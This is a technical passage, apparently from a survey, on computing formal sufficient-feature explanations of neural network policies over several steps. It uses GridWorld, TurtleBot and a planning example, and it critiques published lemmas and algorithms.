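Such an explanation identifies readings, collected over the whole run, that were together enough to account for the agent's actions. In one of the paper's examples, GridWorld, an agent moves around a grid towards a target. Five features explain a run of eight steps: some location readings at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth. The sensor reading isn't known at step one, so the explanation is a conditional statement about the future. If the agent gets to step six, and the sensor reading and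 the other fixed features match the recorded run, then the eight actions will be the same. The explanation doesn't predict the run from its first state, and it doesn't cover what happens if the sensor reading is different.

### Features of the starting state only

The definition in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* does support such predictions, but it requires a stronger assumption. In the planning problems that Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux study, a known model lists each action's preconditions and effects. An action sets the features named in its effects and leaves all others unchanged, so a state and an action determine the next state. A set E of features of the starting state s(1) is sufficient if the policy takes the actions a(1), …, a(k), in that order, from every state that agrees with s(1) on E.

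Their example is a traveller called Yvette, who has to use a toll road to reach her holiday destination. She can pay cash at the toll gate or buy a weekly pass online. It is a sunny Friday, and she is at home with neither cash nor a pass. She follows this policy:

1. If she has passed the toll gate, has a pass or has cash, she drives towards her destination.
2. Otherwise, if she isn't at the cash machine, she drives there.
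3. Otherwise, if it is sunny, she withdraws cash.
4. Otherwise, she buys a pass online.

Yvette drives to the cash machine, withdraws cash and continues to her destination. The day of the week doesn't affect these decisions, so the explanation omits "Friday". It must include her lack of cash and of a pass, since with either one she would have skipped the cash machine. The weather doesn't affect her first action, because the second rule applies in both rain and sunshine. But if it were raining, she would drive to the cash machine and then buy a pass online, which she could have done from home. The explanation of the whole sequence therefore includes "sunny", although the explanation of the first action does not. Seeing "sunny" in the longer explanation gives a user a reason to look for a flaw in the policy.

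An explanation of this kind identifies facts about the starting state that are enough to determine the whole sequence of actions. Selvey and colleagues require the policy to choose only actions whose preconditions hold, so the explanation also guarantees that the plan can be carried out from every starting state it covers. They also add an action that is available only once the agent has reached its goal. If the explained sequence ends with that action, the plan reaches the goal from every covered starting state.

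The two definitions agree on sets of starting features when the model is deterministic, meaning that the transition relation allows exactly one next state for each state and action. Each starting state then has only one run to check, so a set E of starting features is sufficient in the sense of Selvey and colleagues exactly when (E, ∅, …, ∅) satisfies equation 4. The complete starting state is always sufficient in a deterministic model, but it may not be when several next states are possible, as the run from (1,1,0) showed. This is why Bassan and colleagues need features from later steps.

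### Writing a transition relation

In GridWorld, the policy receives eight numbers: the agent's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates and an obstacle reading for each of the four directions. The coordinates run from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An obstacle reading is 1 if there is an obstacle on the next square, ½ if the nearest one is two squares away, and 0 if it is farther away. Most of the relation is simple to write down. A move changes the agent's coordinate along the direction of travel by 0.1 and leaves its other coordinate and the target's coordinates unchanged.

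The rules for the obstacle readings must be looser because the agent has no map. When it moves right, the reading to its right can stay the same or rise by ½, and the reading to its left can stay the same or fall by ½. The rules don't constrain the readings above and below it, because the agent now looks along a new column. A single move can therefore lead to many possible next states.

TurtleBot's sensors make this harder, because they measure distances on a continuous scale. A query about several steps has to prevent obstacles from vanishing between one step and the next. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) solved this in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, where they investigated whether such a robot could get stuck turning left and right forever. They set the angle between neighbouring laser beams to 30°, the angle of a single turn. If the seven readings from left to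 right are l1, …, l7 and the robot turns right, the readings shift one place to the left and become l2, …, l8, where only l8 is new. A left turn shifts them the other way. The robot turns on the spot, so its distance to the target stays the same and its angle to the target changes by 30°.

This "sliding window" also shrinks the verifier's search space, since most of each new state is a copy of the old one. It works only for turns, because after the robot moves 5 cm forward, the beams hit different points on the obstacles and no simple equation connects the old readings with the new ones. Bassan and colleagues therefore consider only TurtleBot runs in which every step, except possibly the last, is a turn.

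### When the relation is too loose or too tight

A relation that allows impossible transitions is too loose. Any sufficient set found with it is still valid for the real system, because the real runs are among those the verifier checked. But, as with a single action, the set may contain more features than necessary. If T allowed any state to follow any other, equation 4 would split into a separate condition for each step. The robot's smallest explanation for (1,1,1) and (1,0,1) would then grow from one feature to two, ({x3}, {x3}). Equation 4 is also slightly loose, because it doesn't require the alternative runs to begin in a permitted initial state, as Bassan and colleagues require of a recorded run.

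A relation that excludes possible transitions is too tight, and this is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose x3 can drop to 0 between steps. The robot could then move from (1,1,1) to (1,0,0) and stop, even though ({x3}, ∅) supposedly guarantees that it goes twice. The verifier can't find this counterexample because the relation excludes it from the query. If no sequence of k states satisfies T, every set is sufficient, including the empty one.

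A deterministic model tends to fail in both ways at once because it allows only one next state. If that state is wrong, the model has also excluded the right one. In Yvette's model no action changes the weather, so if it is sunny at home, it is still sunny at the cash machine. If it can start raining on the way, the explanation no longer guarantees her second action.

GridWorld's obstacle readings show how easily this happens. As well as the rules above, the appendix to the paper requires the old and new readings in the direction of travel to add up to 0, ½ or 1, and it requires the same of the readings in the opposite direction. The following table compares what can happen on the grid with what the rules allow:

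| Sensor faces | Reading before the move | Possible readings after it | Allowed without the sum rule | Allowed with the sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forwards | 0 | 0 or ½ | 0 or ½ | 0 or ½ |
| forwards | ½ | 1 | ½ or 1 | ½ |
| forwards | 1 | none (collision) | 1 | none |
| backwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| backwards | ½ | 0 | 0 or ½ | 0 or ½ |
| backwards | 1 | ½ | ½ or 1 | none |

Without the sum rule, the relation allows some impossible moves but excludes no possible ones. The rule makes it exclude two ordinary moves, stepping from two squares away to the square next to an obstacle and stepping directly away from an adjacent obstacle. The rule may be a misprint, and the code published with the paper may do something else, so anyone relying on the GridWorld explanations should check the code.

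Recorded runs provide an easy test for this kind of error. Every recorded transition should satisfy T, and one that doesn't proves that T is too tight. Passing the test can't show that T is loose enough, because a later run may contain a new transition that doesn't satisfy T.

A relation can also be too tight because it leads to dead ends. TurtleBot's angle to the target must stay between 0 and 1 and doesn't wrap around. If the angle is 0.05 and the robot turns right, the next angle would be about −0.03, so no next state exists, although a real robot would keep turning. Equation 4 considers only alternative runs that last for all k steps, so a starting state from which the policy reaches a dead end sooner can't count as a counterexample, whatever the policy does there. The same problem arises with moving forward, for which the TurtleBot relation has no rule. If the missing rule means that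 no state may follow, a sufficient set need not rule out states in which the policy would drive forward at the first step.

### Changes that would have altered the run

Contrastive sets also extend to several steps. A list C = (C1, …, Ck) is contrastive if some run of k states obeys T, agrees with the recorded run on every feature outside C, and contains at least one action that differs from the recorded one.

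For the robot's run through (1,1,1) and (1,0,1), the only minimal contrastive set is ({x3}, {x3}). Changing x3 at both steps gives (1,1,0) and (1,0,0), and the robot goes at the first but stops at the second. x3 has to keep the same value from one step to the next, so it can't change at only one of them.

A change that would alter an action when we look at one step in isolation may therefore need support from earlier steps. At (1,0,1), changing x3 alone is enough to make the robot stop. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three possibilities for such a change:

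- It is *dependent* if it also requires changes at earlier steps. This is the case for x3, because it persists.
- It is *independent* if it can happen without any earlier change. This would be the case if x3 could vary freely between steps.
- It is *spurious* if no permitted run contains it. This would be the case if T required x3 to be 1 after every move.

The duality from the single-step case still holds, so the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. Here the only contrastive set has two members, x3 at the first step and x3 at the second. This gives two abductive explanations, ({x3}, ∅) and (∅, {x3}), the second of which fixes nothing at the first step.

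### Later features that explain earlier actions

The pair (∅, {x3}) satisfies equation 4. If x3 is 1 at the second step, it must also have been 1 at the first, because it persists, so the robot goes both times. Both (∅, {x3}) and ({x3}, ∅) are smallest explanations, with one feature each, and the formula does not rank one above the other.

This inference is sound, since a later reading can be evidence of an earlier one, but it is a strange explanation of the first action, because the robot had not yet made the second observation when it acted. Neither paper discusses this consequence, which affects any feature that persists. For example, GridWorld's target never moves, so if an explanation of an eight-step run fixes a target coordinate at the first step, it could instead fix that coordinate at any of the other seven.

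The consequences are worse for features that the agent's own actions change. Suppose the GridWorld agent moves right seven times in an eight-step run, so that its horizontal coordinate rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Each move changes this coordinate by at most 0.1, so the agent can gain 0.7 in seven moves only by moving right every time. Fixing the horizontal coordinate at the first and last steps therefore forces the first seven actions. This follows from the transition relation alone, so it would hold for any network, including an untrained one. For a run that changes direction, fixing both coordinates at every step has the same effect, because the four actions lead to four different squares. The last action is not forced in this way, because the run contains no position after it.

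These two coordinates meet the formal standard for the first seven actions, but they tell us nothing about why the policy chose them. They amount to saying that the agent moved right because it ended up further to the right. A search for the smallest sufficient set may even favour features like these, because two of them can take the place of all the readings that the policy used. (Whether a given algorithm can return them depends on how it searches.)

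Bassan and colleagues probably didn't intend to allow this. They claim in a lemma that if we remove features from step i of an explanation, while all features at later steps are fixed, the actions before step i are still forced. The explanation (∅, {x3}) is a counterexample. After we remove x3 from the second step, nothing is fixed, so the robot can start in (0,0,0) and stop immediately. In their proof, they assume that the features fixed before step i are enough to force the actions before step i, but equation 4 doesn't guarantee that.

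### Prefix-sufficient sets

The remedy is to turn that assumption into part of the definition. Call a list E = (E1, …, Ek) *prefix-sufficient* if the features fixed up to each step force the action at that step. (The term comes from neither paper.) Formally, for every i from 1 to k and all states x(1), …, x(i),

[T(x(t), N(x(t)), x(t+1)) for every t < i, and x(t)_j = s(t)_j for every t ≤ i and every j in Et] → N(x(i)) = a(i).

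Every prefix-sufficient list satisfies equation 4. Suppose the states x(1), …, x(k) obey T and agree with the recorded run on all the fixed features. For each i, the first i states also obey T and agree with the recorded run on the features fixed up to step i, so N(x(i)) = a(i) by prefix-sufficiency. This holds for every i, so all k actions match the recorded ones, as equation 4 requires.

The converse is false, because (∅, {x3}) satisfies equation 4 but fails the new condition at i = 1. With nothing fixed at the first step, the robot could be in (0,0,0). The stricter definition also changes which sets are minimal:

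| Features fixed at steps 1 and 2 | Under equation 4 | Under prefix-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ({x3}, ∅) | abductive explanation | abductive explanation |
| (∅, {x3}) | abductive explanation | not sufficient |
| ({x3}, {x3}) | sufficient, but one feature is unnecessary | sufficient, but one feature is unnecessary |
| ({x1, x2}, {x3}) | sufficient, but x1 and x2 are unnecessary | abductive explanation |

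The last row fits the ordinary idea of an explanation quite well. The robot went at first because x1 and x2 were both 1, and it went again because x3 was 1. Under Equation 4, the first part is redundant, because the value of x3 at the first step can be inferred from its value at the second.

Prefix-sufficiency also handles dead ends, because the condition for step i doesn't require a state after x(i). An altered state in which the policy takes a different action therefore counts as a counterexample even if the run can't continue from there. If TurtleBot would drive forward at a step where it actually turned, the condition for that step fails even though T has no rule for forward moves. Once the conditions for the earlier steps hold, the network takes the recorded actions at those steps, so T only has to describe what follows those actions. Those rules must still be correct. If the angle fails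 to wrap around after a recorded turn, some real runs remain uncovered.

Explanations as Selvey and colleagues define them are always prefix-sufficient, because they fix features only in the starting state and those features force the whole sequence, including the first i actions for every i. An explanation with features from several steps may not be prefix-sufficient, so one has to check. For the GridWorld explanation, which includes a sensor reading at step six, this means checking whether the features fixed at the first step force the first five actions without that reading.

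A prefix-sufficient set can be larger than the smallest set that satisfies equation 4, because it may need features that could otherwise be omitted by inferring earlier actions from later positions. The larger size is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to be about the policy.

### Chance in the environment and in the policy

Both definitions assume a deterministic policy, but they differ in how they can handle an unpredictable environment. A transition relation can list every possible next state without probabilities. An explanation in the style of Bassan and colleagues must then hold for all of these states, however unlikely, except those ruled out by the features it fixes at later steps. It still explains only the actions in the recorded run.

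Selvey and colleagues suggest, but have not implemented, a different extension. If actions have random outcomes, the policy could produce many sequences from the same starting state, which together form a tree. The tree is finite if the number of steps and the number of outcomes are limited. The explanation would then be a set of features of the starting state that forces the policy's action at every point in the tree that the agent could reach.

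Suppose that Yvette's cash machine sometimes fails. After she tries to withdraw money, she either drives on with cash or is still at the machine without any. In the second branch, her policy makes her try again because it is sunny. An explanation would have to cover both branches, whereas an explanation of the recorded run could include "has cash" among the features of a later step. The computation needed to cover every branch grows quickly, because ten actions with two outcomes each can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences.

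Random policies are harder still to explain, because the decision is a probability distribution over actions. Selvey and colleagues say that the solver would have to prove that the policy can't return a different distribution. Taken literally, few short explanations would meet this requirement. Suppose the robot used softmax to turn its two scores into probabilities. At (1,1,1) the scores are 3 for going and 0.5 for stopping, so it would go with probability 0.92. If x1 changed to 0, the score for going would fall to 2 and the probability to 0.82. Changing x2 has the same effect, and changing x3 has a larger one, so all three features would have to be fixed to keep the distribution exactly the same. A useful definition would probably have to tolerate small differences, or require only that the probability of the chosen action stays above some threshold.

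Amir and colleagues avoided the problem by training some of their policies to act randomly and then treating them as deterministic for verification. They point out that their method can show that a violation is possible for a random policy, but not how likely it is. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) start from random decision processes, but look for causes of the agent's decisions rather than features that guarantee them.

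## Computing an explanation of several steps

As with a single action, a verifier tests candidate sets of features. The procedures for several steps differ in how much of the run each query includes, which affects the computation required and the resulting explanation. Bassan and colleagues describe four procedures, and *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* adds another for problems with known action effects.

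The test case is again the robot's run through (1,1,1) and (1,0,1). The robot goes both times, and only x3 has to keep its value.

### Unrolling the policy

The most direct method, called unrolling, puts the whole of equation 4 into one query. It makes k copies of the network, gives each copy its own state as input, and joins the copies with the transition relation. The verifier then searches for a run that agrees with the recorded one on the fixed features but contains at least one different action. Unrolling produces one large network, which any single-step algorithm can explain.

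The robot's unrolled network has six inputs, so deletion takes six queries. If it tests the features in chronological order, it drops x1 and x2 at the first step because x3 is still fixed at 1 there. It then drops x3 at the first step because x3 is fixed at the second step and can't have changed in between. At the second step it drops x1 and x2 but has to keep x3, the only feature left. The result is (∅, {x3}), the odd explanation in which a later reading explains an earlier action. If deletion starts with the second step instead, it returns ({x3}, ∅).

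Testing late features first does not always avoid the problem. Suppose x3 can fall from 1 to 0 between steps but can't rise. Then even the complete first state does not determine the second action, so deletion has to keep x3 at the second step. But if x3 is 1 at the second step, it was also 1 at the first, so deletion then drops every feature of the first step and again returns (∅, {x3}).

Unrolling also takes a lot of computation. The GridWorld policy has two hidden layers of eight neurons, so a query about eight steps contains 128 hidden neurons instead of 16. For TurtleBot, with two layers of 32, the number rises from 64 to 512. Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Bassan and colleagues look for ways to avoid the extra copies.

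### Explaining each step alone

The alternative that takes the least computation explains each action separately, without using the transition relation, and joins the results. The robot's action has two abductive explanations at (1,1,1), {x3} and {x1, x2}, but only {x3} at (1,0,1), so the joined explanation is either ({x3}, {x3}) or ({x1, x2}, {x3}).

A joined explanation is always sufficient, because the features fixed at each step force that step's action by themselves. It is often longer than necessary, as ({x3}, {x3}) is here, even though each step's explanation is as small as possible.

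The method of joining explanations never uses the transition relation, so a mistake in that relation can't invalidate the result. GridWorld's printed rules exclude some ordinary moves, and joined explanations are the only ones that don't depend on whether those rules are a misprint. The steps are also independent, so a computer can process them in parallel.

### Working forward

Forward deletion uses the transition relation but needs only one copy of the network per query. It starts with every feature fixed at every step. First it shrinks the set at step 1 until that set is an abductive explanation of the first action. It leaves the result alone from then on and shrinks the set at step 2, and so on to step k. To test a candidate at step i, it checks whether, for all states x(1), …, x(i),

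[T(x(t), a(t), x(t+1)) for every t < i, and x(t)_j = s(t)_j for every t ≤ i and every j in Et] → N(x(i)) = a(i).

This is the condition for prefix-sufficiency with the network's output N(x(t)) replaced by the recorded action a(t) in the transition relation. The replacement is valid because the algorithm has already processed the earlier steps. For any x(1) that agrees with the recorded state on E1, the network outputs a(1). The transition to x(2) therefore follows a(1), and E1 and E2 together force a(2). The same reasoning applies up to step i − 1, so the query need not compute the earlier actions. It contains i states, i − 1 transitions and one copy of the network, applied to the last state.

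Knowing the earlier actions also simplifies the transitions. If an action is unknown, the query has to include the rules for every possible action and select between them, but if TurtleBot is known to have turned right, the query needs only the equations for a right turn.

With k steps and m features per state, forward deletion takes k × m queries, as many as deletion on the unrolled network. If it tests the robot's features in the order x1, x2, x3, it reduces the first step to {x3}. That fixes x3 at the second step as well, so it can drop all three features there and return ({x3}, ∅), the result that Bassan and colleagues give for this run. If it tests x3 first, the outcome is different:

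| Step | Feature tested | Left fixed at that step | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x3 | x1, x2 | UNSAT | drop x3 |
| 1 | x1 | x2 | SAT: (0,1,0) | keep x1 |
| 1 | x2 | x1 | SAT: (1,0,0) | keep x2 |
| 2 | x3 | x1, x2 | SAT: (1,1,0), then (1,0,0) | keep x3 |
| 2 | x1 | x2, x3 | UNSAT | drop x1 |
| 2 | x2 | x3 | UNSAT | drop x2 |

The result is ({x1, x2}, {x3}), with three features.

### Whether the forward result is minimal

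Forward deletion does not always return a minimal explanation under the definition that Bassan and colleagues give. They state that it does, on the grounds that removing any remaining feature would allow the action at that step to change. But the set ({x1, x2}, {x3}) contains (∅, {x3}), which already satisfies equation 4.

The error comes from the lemma in the previous section, whose proof assumes that if a set explains a whole run, its first part explains the first part of the run. This first causes a wrong result when the verifier tests x1 at step 1. At that point x2 is still fixed at step 1, and all three features are fixed at step 2. Following the lemma, the algorithm ignores step 2 and checks only the first action. The verifier returns (0,1,0), where the robot stops, so the algorithm keeps x1. But x3 is 0 in that state and 1 in the fixed second state, so no permitted run contains both.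 With Equation 4, the algorithm could have dropped x1. The latest version of the paper, which Bassan and colleagues posted in October 2023, still contains the lemma.

The mistake affects only the SAT answers. An UNSAT answer still proves that the candidate is sufficient, so the explanations that forward deletion returns are valid. A SAT answer shows that the features fixed up to step i do not determine the action at step i, but features fixed later might still rule out the counterexample.

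That is exactly the test for prefix-sufficiency, and the algorithm is correct under this stricter definition. Neither paper proves this, but the proof is short. When the algorithm finishes step i, the features fixed up to that step force a(i), and the algorithm never changes them afterwards. The final list is therefore prefix-sufficient.

To show that the final list is minimal, take any feature f that remains at step i. The algorithm kept f because the verifier found states x(1), …, x(i) in which the action at step i changes once f is free. Later deletions at step i only freed more features, so these states still agree with every feature fixed in the final list except f. Features at later steps don't affect the condition for step i. The list without f is therefore not prefix-sufficient. Checking single removals is enough to prove minimality, as with a single action.

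Running deletion on the unrolled network, starting from the forward result, would give an explanation that is minimal under equation 4. For the robot, this would turn ({x1, x2}, {x3}) into (∅, {x3}). The shorter explanation meets the published definition but explains less well why the robot went the first time, so the deletion is probably not worth running.

The forward result may still not have the fewest features. Deletion at step 1 considers only the first action, so it may drop a feature that would have been useful later, as it did with x3. Testing the features that persist last is a sensible precaution, since keeping one of them may make several features unnecessary at later steps.

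Bassan and colleagues propose a recursive search that works forward to find the smallest explanation. It tries every sufficient set for the first step, continues from each to the second step, and returns the smallest list it has found. The search must include sets with features that the current action doesn't need. Suppose the robot is in (1,1,0) twice and has a fourth sensor, x4, that the policy ignores. If x4 is 1, x1 and x2 are certain to be 1 at the next step; if it is 0, they can take any values. When x4 is 1 at the first step, ({x1, x2, x4}, ∅) explains both actions with three features. A search limited to abductive explanations of the first action would drop x4 and return ({x1, x2}, {x1, x2}), which has four. The pseudocode loops over all subsets, but as printed it stops before choosing any features for the last step, so an implementation should run one level further.

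### Working backward from contrastive sets

Trying every subset of features at every step soon becomes impractical, so Bassan and colleagues also developed a method based on contrastive sets, which are sets of features whose change could have altered the run. The method collects these sets and then computes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each.

The search begins at individual steps, where contrastive sets take fairly little computation to find. For each step, the verifier tests single features, then pairs, then larger sets, skipping any that contain a contrastive set it has already found. The algorithm then checks whether each change could occur in the run. For a set found at step i, it fixes the recorded state at step i − 1 and checks whether the change at step i is still possible. If it is, the set is independent and the algorithm adds it to the collection unchanged.

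If it isn't, the algorithm frees each non-empty subset of features at step i − 1 in turn (up to 511 subsets for TurtleBot). Every subset that makes the change possible yields a longer contrastive set covering both steps. The original set is then dependent, and the algorithm checks the longer set against step i − 2 in the same way. If no subset works, the algorithm discards the original set as spurious. Bassan and colleagues call this reverse incremental enumeration. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the recursion goes back only as far as the dependencies do.

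For the robot, the first step contributes {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. At the second step the only minimal contrastive set is {x3}, and it depends on x3 also changing at the first. The collection is therefore

({x1, x3}, ∅), ({x2, x3}, ∅) and ({x3}, {x3}).

The first step's x3 belongs to all three, so the method returns ({x3}, ∅).

According to a second lemma, this search is complete. The claim is that if a(i) is the first action that a minimal contrastive set can change, the set contains features at step i and none at later steps, and has no gap between its earliest step and step i. The absence of gaps makes sense because an untouched step has exactly its recorded state, so changes before it can't influence anything after it.

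The claim about later steps has the same flaw as the lemma behind forward deletion. Suppose the robot's two states occur in the opposite order, (1,0,1) and then (1,1,1). The robot stops at the first step only if x3 changes there. But x3 must then change at the second step too, so the minimal contrastive set is ({x3}, {x3}), even though the first action has already changed.

The method again makes sense for prefix-sufficient sets, because a list is prefix-sufficient exactly when, for every step i, it hits every change to features up to step i that can alter the action a(i). The three sets in the robot's collection are the minimal changes of this kind. Their minimal hitting sets are ({x3}, ∅) and ({x1, x2}, {x3}), which are the two abductive explanations under prefix-sufficiency. So if the collection is complete, the method finds a smallest prefix-sufficient explanation.

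This explanation may be larger than the smallest one under equation 4. Suppose the third sensor reads 1 exactly when x1 and x2 were both 1 at the previous step, and the robot goes from (1,1,0) to (0,0,1). Fixing x3 at the second step satisfies equation 4 with one feature, because x3 = 1 implies that x1 and x2 were both 1 at the first step. Reverse enumeration returns ({x1, x2}, ∅), which has two features and explains the actions in the order they happened.

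A more serious, separate problem is that the algorithm can return an insufficient set. Suppose the robot is in (1,1,1) at both steps, and that after any move x1 and x2 must be equal, while x3 may take any value. At the second step the single-step search finds {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Each would change only one of the two linked readings, which is impossible, so the algorithm discards both as spurious. Changing all three readings is possible and makes the robot stop, but the algorithm never tests {x1, x2, x3} because it skips sets that contain a contrastive set already found at that step. It therefore has only the first step's sets to hit, and returns ({x3}, ∅). The robot could then move to (0,0,0) and stop, so this set doesn't explain the second action. A correct smallest explanation is ({x3}, {x1}).

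This failure can occur whenever a spurious set lies inside a larger, possible one. Limits on single features can also cause it. For example, the agent in GridWorld can't be in the leftmost column just after moving right. A change that needs that position is therefore spurious, but a larger change that puts the agent elsewhere may not be. This diagnosis is based on the printed pseudocode, and the code that Bassan and colleagues released in July 2023 may behave differently.

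A simple repair is to use the hitting-set loop for single actions with one change. The loop now tests each candidate with the queries from forward deletion, one step at a time, and takes its next contrastive set from the first SAT answer. When all k queries return UNSAT, the candidate is a smallest prefix-sufficient list. The loop can start from whatever reverse enumeration has found, or from nothing, and it needs only one network per query. Neither paper describes this version, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

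### Following known effects from the starting state

Selvey and colleagues, who fix only features of the starting state, also begin with unrolling, which they call the naive algorithm. They then avoid it by using the known effects of each action.

Let z1 be a partial state, which assigns the recorded values to some features of the starting state and leaves the rest open. Overwriting z1 with the effects of the first action gives z2. Features named in the effects take their new values, even if they were open before, and the others stay the same. Repeating this with each recorded action gives z3, z4 and so on. By Theorem 1 in the paper, z1 explains the whole sequence exactly when, at every step i, the partial state zi alone forces the action a(i). Each of these conditions is an ordinary single-step query, with no extra networks or transition constraints, because zi already includes the effects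 of the earlier actions.

To prove one direction, suppose every zi forces its action, and take any starting state that agrees with z1. The policy chooses a(1). The next state agrees with z2 because each feature in z2 either was set by a(1) or kept its value from z1. The policy therefore chooses a(2), and the same argument applies to each later step.

The proof of the other direction must rule out a failure like the one in the previous example, where a query covers states that the run can't reach. Suppose z1 explains the sequence, and let y be any state that agrees with z2. One state that leads to y is a copy of y in which each feature that a(1) overwrote has its value from z1, or any value if z1 leaves it open. This earlier state agrees with z1, so the policy chooses a(1) there, which leads to y. Since z1 explains the sequence, the policy must choose a(2) in y. The same construction works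 backwards from any later step. The states that agree with zi are therefore exactly those that the agent can reach at step i, and the separate queries cover no others.

The algorithm begins with the complete starting state and tries to remove one feature at a time. For each feature, it tests every step of the run in order. If a test fails, it puts the feature back. If an action overwrites the feature, it can stop testing that feature early, because from then on the partial states are the same whether or not the feature was fixed at the start.

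The robot's run fits this setting if going always sets x2 to 0 and changes nothing else. Suppose the algorithm tests x3 first:

| Feature removed | Test at step 1 | Test at step 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 force "go" | x1 = 1, x2 = 0 do not | put x3 back |
| x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1 force "go" | x2 = 0, x3 = 1 force "go" | drop x1 |
| x2 | x3 = 1 forces "go" | not needed, since going overwrites x2 | drop x2 |

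It returns {x3} after five queries. Forward deletion with the same order and the same effects would still return ({x1, x2}, {x3}), because it finishes the first step before it considers the second, whereas the planning algorithm checks the whole run before it drops anything.

With n steps and m features, the algorithm makes at most n × m solver calls, and early stopping usually avoids some of them. In the task where a robot carries balls between rooms, the number of calls rose from 16 for a three-step plan to 1,442 for a 41-step plan. Selvey and colleagues also tested whether the order in which features are removed matters. They measured each feature's sensitivity, meaning how close any change to that feature alone came to altering one of the actions, and removed features in increasing and in decreasing order of sensitivity. In three of their four domains, all except a car-parking problem,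 the order changed the size of the explanation and the running time only moderately.

The theorem depends on unconditional effects. Suppose that going sets x2 to 0 only if x3 is 1. Fixing x1 and x2 at the start is then enough to guarantee both actions, because the next state is (1,0,1) if x3 is 1 and (1,1,0) if x3 is 0, and the robot goes in both. But a partial state can't represent the link between x2 and x3. It can record only that x1 is 1 and the other two are unknown, so it also covers the unreachable state (1,0,0), where the robot stops. The single-step test would therefore reject a valid explanation.

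Background knowledge about which states can occur causes a similar difficulty. Suppose x3 is never 1 unless x1 is also 1, and that going takes the robot from (1,1,1) to (1,1,0) by setting x2 to 1 and x3 to 0. Fixing x3 at 1 at the start is enough, because x1 must then be 1 and will stay 1. But after the first action x3 is 0, and the rule no longer constrains x1. If the algorithm tests the features in the order x1, x2, x3, it keeps x1 and returns {x1, x3}, which is sufficient but not minimal. Selvey and colleagues note both limits and point out that unrolling handles conditional effects and keeps explanations minimal when there is background knowledge.

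Combining ideas from the two papers seems to give a solution that needs less computation. The method fixes features only in the starting state and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it runs the forward queries for steps 1 to k, stopping at the first failure. These queries contain the actual transitions instead of a partial state, so they keep the link between x2 and x3, and they can include background knowledge as further constraints. The method still needs at most k × m queries for the removals, with one network in each. It finds {x1, x2} in the conditional example and, if it tests the other features first, {x3} in the example with background knowledge. Running the same queries before removing any features shows whether the complete starting state is sufficient. If it isn't, no explanation in terms of the starting state exists.

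### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends mostly on what the explanation is for:

| Aim | Procedure | What it guarantees | Networks per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick answer, or one that doesn't rely on the transition relation | Explain each step alone | Prefix-sufficient, often with unnecessary features | 1 |
| No unnecessary features, with each action explained by what came before | Forward deletion | Minimal among prefix-sufficient sets | 1 |
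| No unnecessary features under equation 4 | Deletion on the unrolled network | Minimal, but later readings may explain earlier actions | k |
| The fewest features | Hitting sets, tested with forward queries | Smallest prefix-sufficient set | 1 |
| Facts about the starting state only | The planning algorithm | Minimal if effects are known and unconditional and there is no background knowledge | 1 |

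Forward deletion is a good default because it handles uncertain transitions and needs no separate check for prefix-sufficiency. Running it with two or three different orders and keeping the shortest result can avoid unusually long explanations and takes little computation.

Guaranteeing the fewest features is much harder. According to *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, in many cases this takes too much computation to be practical even for a single output, since there can be exponentially many minimal explanations to search. Over several steps there are k times as many features to choose from. But one can stop the hitting-set loop early, once its lower bound shows that the forward result is within a feature or two of the smallest explanation.

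When its assumptions hold, the planning algorithm is the natural choice for a prediction from the starting state. Its output is also the easiest to read, because it is a single list of facts that were true before the agent acted. In a sensor-driven task such as TurtleBot, an explanation usually has to include later readings too.

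## How the cost grows with the number of steps

A longer run requires more queries, and in some procedures each query also becomes harder. The harder queries can take so much longer that a procedure with ten times as many easier queries finishes sooner.

### Many small queries or a few large ones

Unrolling a network with r ReLUs over k steps produces r·k ReLUs and up to 2^(r·k) combinations of modes, so doubling the number of steps squares this maximum. For the GridWorld policy, the maximum is 65,536 combinations for one step and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, for eight. For TurtleBot, it rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁵¹².

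The number of queries that deletion needs grows only linearly with the number of steps. Working forward through the steps avoids the extra copies of the network without adding queries.

In planning, explanations fix only features of the starting state, so there is a trade-off between the number of queries and the size of each. For a problem with 20 features and ten steps, the naive algorithm in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* makes 20 queries, each containing ten copies of the network, while the faster algorithm makes up to 200 queries with one copy each. If the network had 16 ReLUs, there would be up to 20 × 2¹⁶⁰ cases (about 3 × 10⁴⁹) for the naive algorithm and up to 200 × 2¹⁶ (about 13 million) for the faster one.

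These worst-case bounds are poor predictors of actual running times, because a verifier rarely has to check every combination. Bassan and colleagues completed deletion on the unrolled network for 98% of their GridWorld runs. At least one of those runs had 14 steps, for which the bound is 2²²⁴ combinations.

Verification remains NP-complete, and finding a smallest sufficient set remains Σ₂ᴾ-complete, for any number of steps written out in full, because the unrolled network is just a larger network with extra constraints. The increase in size affects the search for a smallest set more, since that search may need exponentially many queries. For example, an eight-step GridWorld run has 64 features and therefore 2⁶⁴ possible sets.

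### Results for the two navigation tasks

Bassan and colleagues recorded 100 runs for each task. The GridWorld runs came from ten trained agents and lasted 6 to 14 steps, and the TurtleBot runs came from 100 agents and lasted 6 to 8 steps. They then cut each recording into its first step, its first two steps, and so on. This produced 931 GridWorld runs averaging between five and six steps, and 647 TurtleBot runs averaging about 3.8. The time limit was three hours per step, or 24 hours for an eight-step run.

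The table gives the average time, the average number of features with the largest number in brackets, and the share of runs that each method solved within the limit:

| Aim | Method | GridWorld time | GridWorld features | GridWorld solved | TurtleBot time | TurtleBot features | TurtleBot solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | Unrolling | 304 s | 33 (112) | 98% | 1,084 s | 6 (12) | 91.2% |
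| Abductive | Each step alone | 1 s | 34 (97) | 99.9% | 1 s | 24 (54) | 100% |
| Abductive | Forward deletion | 1 s | 18 (78) | 99.7% | 764 s | 6 (10) | 97.1% |
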